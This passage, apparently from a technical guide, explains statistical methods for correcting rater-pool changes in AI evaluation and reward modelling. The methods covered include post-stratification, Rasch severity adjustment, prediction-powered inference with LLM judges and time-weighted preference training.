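Say half of a product's users are under 40, but 80 of a new vendor's 100 raters are. The younger raters give an average score of 70 and the older ones 65, so the raw average is 69. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger raters and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones. The weighted average is 67.5.

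Weighting makes the average noisier, because it now depends heavily on 20 people. The weighted average of these 100 raters is about as precise as an unweighted average of 64. If raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.25, which is worth accepting to remove a bias of 1.5 points. If the two groups differed by only 1 point, the bias would be 0.3 and the weights would add more error than they removed.

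Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied such weights to training data in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They simulated labels for 3,000 tweets from a population in which one half was more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive. When the first half supplied only three of a tweet's nine labels, the researchers copied those three to restore the balance. A classifier trained on the corrected labels estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced sample. Accuracy on yes-or-no labels was about the same with balanced, unbalanced or corrected data, so a team that measures only accuracy could miss both the imbalance and the effect of correcting it. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying labels didn't help on the full set of tweets.

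This simulation is the ideal case for weighting because group membership was the only cause of disagreement. With real raters, weights reduce bias only if the traits used to compute them correlate with the ratings, as Eckman and colleagues acknowledge. Demographics explain so little of the variation between raters that weighting by age and gender will often leave most of a gap uncorrected.

Anchor items can show how much of the difference between two rater pools remains after weighting. Suppose the old pool averages 72 on a set of anchors and the new pool averages 67. After the team weights both pools to the same population, the averages are 71.5 and 67.5. The mix of raters then accounts for one point of the five-point gap, and the team has to find another cause for the other four.

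Weighting by several traits at once creates many small groups. Three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations make 36 cells, and some may contain only a few raters. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, handles this by fitting a model to all the ratings, estimating an average for every cell, and combining the estimates according to each cell's share of the population. In a simple version, a cell's estimate is a compromise between its own average and what the model predicts from similar cells. The cell's own average gets the weight

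$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of true cell averages around the prediction and $V$ is the sampling variance of this cell's average. If four raters average 50 and the model predicts 60, with $\tau^2 = 25$ and $V = 100/4 = 25$, the estimate is 55.

Petrova and colleagues used this approach for Prolific's comparison of 28 chatbots. Their model gives each chatbot an overall skill score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and they weighted the results using American and British census data. The model estimated a 95.6% probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best chatbot. The model adds these adjustments together, so it can't represent a preference that appears only in one combination of traits. Homan and colleagues found effects specific to combinations of ethnicity and gender in safety ratings.

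### Adjusting for severity

Weighting can't help if the new raters are harsher than old raters of the same age and background. When raters share some items, a team can estimate each person's severity and remove it. The correction that Zhang and Esposito applied to two reviewers of job interviews is a simple case. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, does the same for many raters and several criteria:

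$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives output $n$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $i$. The output's quality is $\theta_n$, the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion is $\delta_i$, and the rater's severity is $\rho_j$. The last term, $\tau_{jk}$, describes how readily this rater uses each step of the scale, including any tendency to avoid the extremes. If one rater has a 50% chance of giving a 6 rather than a 5, a rater who is one unit more severe but otherwise the same has a 27% chance.

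*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) fitted this model to scores from OpenAI's summarisation project. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four criteria. Three raters were consistently lenient, and three others tended to be severe. T5, which OpenAI had not trained on human feedback, had the highest raw average of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people.

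Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked good only because lenient raters scored them, but their data give some reason to doubt this. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate statistical model for each source because they couldn't estimate a joint one. The separate models may not share a zero point, so differences between their scales could explain part of the new ranking. The result, which they call a proof of concept, shows that the choice of adjustment can change a ranking, but it is less clear which ranking is right.

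Like the correction for the interview reviewers, the method works only if raters score some of the same items. Each rater must also be consistent. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch measurement to LLM evaluation, explains that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model and does not add terms to accommodate data that don't. In practice, a team would investigate an erratic rater instead of correcting that person's scores.

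*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that raters who differ greatly in severity should give the same comment different scores, and that high agreement can come from a shared bias. A severity adjustment won't remove a bias that all the raters share, because it measures each rater relative to the others.

Standard versions also assume that a rater's severity stays the same from the first item to the last. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) relaxes this assumption, which matters if raters become stricter with experience or careless when tired.

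The adjustment can also remove a real disagreement. In the DICES conversation about a lynching tree, Black raters called the chatbot's reply unsafe much more often than White raters did. If the Black raters in a pool often gave such answers, the model would classify those raters as severe and subtract the difference. That would be reasonable if the target were a fixed safety policy that those raters had misread, but if the target is the public's judgement, it would remove part of what the company wanted to measure.

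### Splicing two series

A team that ran the old and new raters in parallel can use the gap between their scores to put both sets on the same scale. If the old raters averaged 72 and the new ones 66 on the same outputs, the team adds 6 points to every score from the new raters. If the new raters are the public the team wants to serve, it should subtract 6 from the old scores instead, which keeps scores comparable over time under the new raters' standard.

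Adding a constant isn't enough if the new raters also use more of the scale. Suppose the systems' average scores have a standard deviation of 5 points with the old raters and 10 with the new ones. A new score $x$ then converts to

$$72 + \frac{5}{10}(x - 66)$$

so a 76 becomes 77, whereas adding 6 would make it 82. This conversion always matches the two averages and spreads, even if the pools rank the systems in opposite orders. A team should therefore fit it on half of the parallel data and test it on the rest.

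Any error in the measured gap carries over to every later score. If the gap has a standard error of 2 points, averaging a year of spliced scores doesn't reduce that error. The splice also fails if the gap keeps growing, as it seems to have done between Michigan's consumer survey and competing surveys. If the new raters become half a point harsher each month, the spliced series is 6 points too low after a year, although it shows no jump at the switch. Keeping some of the old raters, or having both pools rate a few anchors every quarter, would reveal this drift.

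Teams that only compare outputs don't need a splice when raters become harsher or more lenient by a constant amount. If people change which output they prefer, a splice can't correct for that.

### Combining an LLM judge with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, estimates what people would say about a large set of outputs when they have labelled only some of it. An LLM judge scores everything, and the human labels show how far off it is on average:

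$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{Y}_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(Y_j - \hat{Y}_j)$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the judge's score and $Y$ is the human label. The left-hand sum covers all $n$ outputs, and the right-hand sum covers the $m$ labelled outputs.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 outputs. An expert panel labels another 500, drawn at random from the same source, and accepts 70% of them, while the judge accepts 78% of the same 500. The estimate is

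$$80\% + (70\% - 78\%) = 72\%$$

For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance that simplifies to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{D - (\theta - p)^2}{m}$$

where $p$ is the judge's acceptance rate, $\theta$ is the true one, and $D$ is the share of outputs on which judge and panel disagree. If they disagree on 14%, the standard error is 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 for the panel's 500 labels alone. If they disagree on 27%, it rises to 2.3, and the company would have done better to ignore the judge. A later version called PPI++ avoids this by giving an unreliable judge less influence on the estimate.

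The gains may therefore be small for subjective tasks. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, using a different correction. None would have given a more precise result than using the same number of human labels directly for the evaluation, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise result than using the labels directly.

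PPI gives a wrong estimate when the labelled outputs differ from the rest. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. With those error rates, it would accept 60% of a product's answers when only 50% are correct. If the team labels an old sample in which 75% of answers were correct, the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out, and it accepts 75% of that sample. PPI then makes no correction, and the estimate for the product stays at 60% instead of 50%.

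Lee and colleagues recommend a formula from epidemiology, which uses the two error rates separately:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.60 + 0.70 - 1}{0.70 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.50$$

Here $q_1$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The correction gives the right result even though the old sample had better answers, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both sets.

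A judge's error rates may differ between the models it scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on exam questions. The correction's denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. On biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, it was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. In one comparison, correcting both models with a single set of error rates gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

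Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates on each model before sharing a calibration between models. This uses some of the labels that sharing was supposed to save. The confidence interval for the difference in error rates needs to include zero, but that doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

The labels also have to come from the panel. If the new vendor's workers label the 500 outputs instead, PPI estimates what those workers would accept. More labels make that estimate more precise but no closer to correctness.

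### Recalibrating a judge or reward model

PPI corrects an average but leaves each output's score unchanged. To correct individual scores, a team can collect fresh labels and refit the relation between score and target. In the vendor example used for break tests, the slope $b$ fell from 1.00 to 0.78. Multiplying each margin by 0.78 before converting it to a probability would make the new probabilities right on average.

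This kind of recalibration needs little data because it estimates only one or two numbers. It corrects release thresholds and stated probabilities but not rankings. If raters now prefer different answers, the reward model needs new training data, and an LLM judge needs new instructions or examples.

When the target is a population's preference, the calibrated score should match the share of people who prefer an answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines this target as an average over annotators drawn at random from the population. If a pair splits the population 60–40, the share estimated from ten labels has a standard error of about 15 points, so those labels can easily give the wrong majority. A team needs many labels for each pair to learn where its users disagree, but can spread its labels over many pairs if it only needs an overall calibration curve.

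### Giving older comparisons less weight

After switching vendors, most of the training data still comes from the old raters. Discarding it would waste the comparisons on which the old and new raters agree. Oh and colleagues' reward models did badly when the training data left out shared preferences.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, keep the old comparisons but give them less influence. Their method, NS-DPO, modifies direct preference optimisation, the training method that Ali and colleagues used. It multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

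$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $T$ is the current time step, $t$ is when the rater made the comparison, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps. If preferences changed 20 steps ago in a dataset of 100 equal steps, the newer comparisons make up 20% of the data but get about 65% of the weight. The price is a smaller effective dataset, worth about 39 steps of equally weighted data.

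Son and colleagues created all their shifts artificially. In one test, the reward model PairRM labelled the earlier comparisons and another, ArmoRM, labelled the later ones. NS-DPO predicted the later preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than the standard method when the change was recent and affected most pairs. In another test, opinions moved gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO got over 60% of preferences right, compared with around 55% for standard methods. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

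These shifts were much larger than a change of vendor is likely to cause. In the PairRM test, at least half of the pairs had opposite labels before and after the change, and the two methods performed about equally until more than 70% did. The crowdworkers and experts in Jha's study chose opposite winners in only 9.2% of pairs. NS-DPO did no worse than the standard method when nothing had changed, so it may be a low-risk precaution, but its benefit at realistic levels of disagreement is unproven.

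In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues also chose $\gamma$ using the known date of the change. A team that knows the date could instead weight comparisons by vendor, giving all of the old vendor's comparisons the same lower weight and all of the new vendor's full weight. Weighting by age needlessly reduces the weight of the new vendor's earliest comparisons.

A label's age is also a poor guide to its reliability if raters' accuracy changes within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also identifies nine annotators in an image-labelling dataset who passed its attention checks but became at least 10 points less accurate in the second half of a session. Its proposed system tracks an expert's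 recent record and decides whether to pass the next case to that person or let a model answer. On three tasks, the system beat versions that ignored time, but the experts were simulated, some of them from real annotators' accuracy curves. The system also needs data on whether the expert was right, which most preference datasets don't record.

### Calibrating each rater separately

PEBS, the method Raj tested on PRISM, pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average, using the same formula for $\omega$ as in MRP. Fitting each rater separately produced most of the fall in prediction error, and pulling the fits towards the average reduced the error by another 0.4 points. Part of the gain remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so that part came from learning how high each person usually rates. In a similar test on harm ratings from PluriHarms, the error fell by 9.7%.

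The correction's effect depended on the underlying model. When the reward model learned to score coherence, the correction made predictions worse on two of three Llama models. Demographics could not replace a rater's own rating history. Of six demographic traits, only gender was detectably related to the fitted corrections, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in raters' offsets.

A new vendor's raters have no history, and this exposes a weakness. Suppose each of them scores 12 points lower than the old pool. If ratings have a noise of 23 points and raters' true offsets have a standard deviation of 10, six ratings give a person's own average a weight of

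$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 23^2/6} \approx 0.53$$

The method would estimate an offset of about −6 and miss almost half of the shift. The team should therefore re-estimate the average for the new vendor before calibrating its raters. Even then, PEBS improves the model's predictions of each person's scores, whether or not those scores track the target.

### Keeping groups separate

All the methods so far produce a single score, so they have to resolve disagreements between groups somewhere in the calculation. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes that step explicit. A model learns to predict how individual annotators would label an item. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system combines the predicted verdicts of jurors who fit the description. The jury's make-up therefore stays fixed when the rater pool changes.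 But the predictions still depend on the annotators who supplied labels, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics alone are a poor predictor of ratings by someone whose labels the model hasn't seen.

*ComPO* (2024) keeps communities separate by training a language model on preferences labelled with the Reddit forum they came from. Annotators then judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given forum. For r/Conservative, 50.6% of their labels favoured ComPO's answer over one from a model trained without the forum's name, and the rest either favoured that model or were ties. The r/Conservative result is based on only 29 examples, and results for history forums were mixed.

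Pooling everyone's votes also gives groups different weights that nobody chose. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) breaks down votes from Prolific's chatbot leaderboard by ethnicity. The largest group supplied 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392, so a simple total counts the largest group about ten times as much. On some topics the weights decide the result. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), which estimates ratings separately for each age group, cites a comment that called women's studies dumb. Annotators under 30 rated its offensiveness at 5, while most of those aged 50 and over rated it at 1.

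A team can publish how its conclusion depends on the weights. Suppose 70% of one group prefers model A and 65% of another prefers model B. Model A wins overall if the first group has more than 43% of the weight. Readers who disagree with the team's weights can then see whether their own would change the result.

### How retraining can hide a break

Retraining on the new pool's comparisons will nearly always improve agreement with that pool, even if the model has only copied the new raters' faults. A rise in agreement therefore isn't evidence that the correction worked.

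A better test compares the retrained model with a frozen copy of the old one. Both score the same pairs of outputs, which must be new to both models, and an expert panel decides which output in each pair is better. As with anchor items, about 850 pairs would usually reveal a five-point loss of accuracy if the two models disagree about as often as two raters do. If the retrained model agrees more with the raters and less with the panel, the team should change the raters or their instructions before retraining again.

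The team has to reset its release thresholds after retraining. The language model trained on the faulty rewards keeps what it learned until the team trains it again.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The new pool represents the intended public better | Keep the new ratings and convert old scores to the new scale | A separate random sample of that public agrees with the new pool |
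| The mix of raters changed, but each group judges as before | Post-stratification, or MRP if groups are small | With both pools weighted to the same population, the gap on anchors closes |
| New raters are harsher or more lenient, and some items overlap | Severity adjustment, such as a many-facet Rasch model | Severity estimated on half of the shared items predicts the gap on the other half |
| Scores jumped at a known switch, and both pools ran in parallel | Splice the series | Later parallel ratings show the same gap |
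| Everyone's standard rose together | Measure each system against unchanged models, as Chen and colleagues did | Unchanged models no longer appear to get worse |
| An LLM judge's average is off | PPI with a random sample of target labels | A second random sample gives the same corrected average |
| Scores have the wrong level or scale, but the ranking is sound | Refit the relation between score and target | Predicted probabilities match fresh target labels |
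| The intended public's preferences changed | Retrain with more weight on recent comparisons | Accuracy rises on new ratings the model hasn't seen, topic by topic |
| New raters track correctness less well | Replace or retrain the raters, or rewrite their instructions | Their ratings predict panel verdicts on fixed outputs as well as before |
| Groups within the target population disagree | Model them separately and publish the weights | The conclusion holds under other reasonable weights, or the report states where it reverses |
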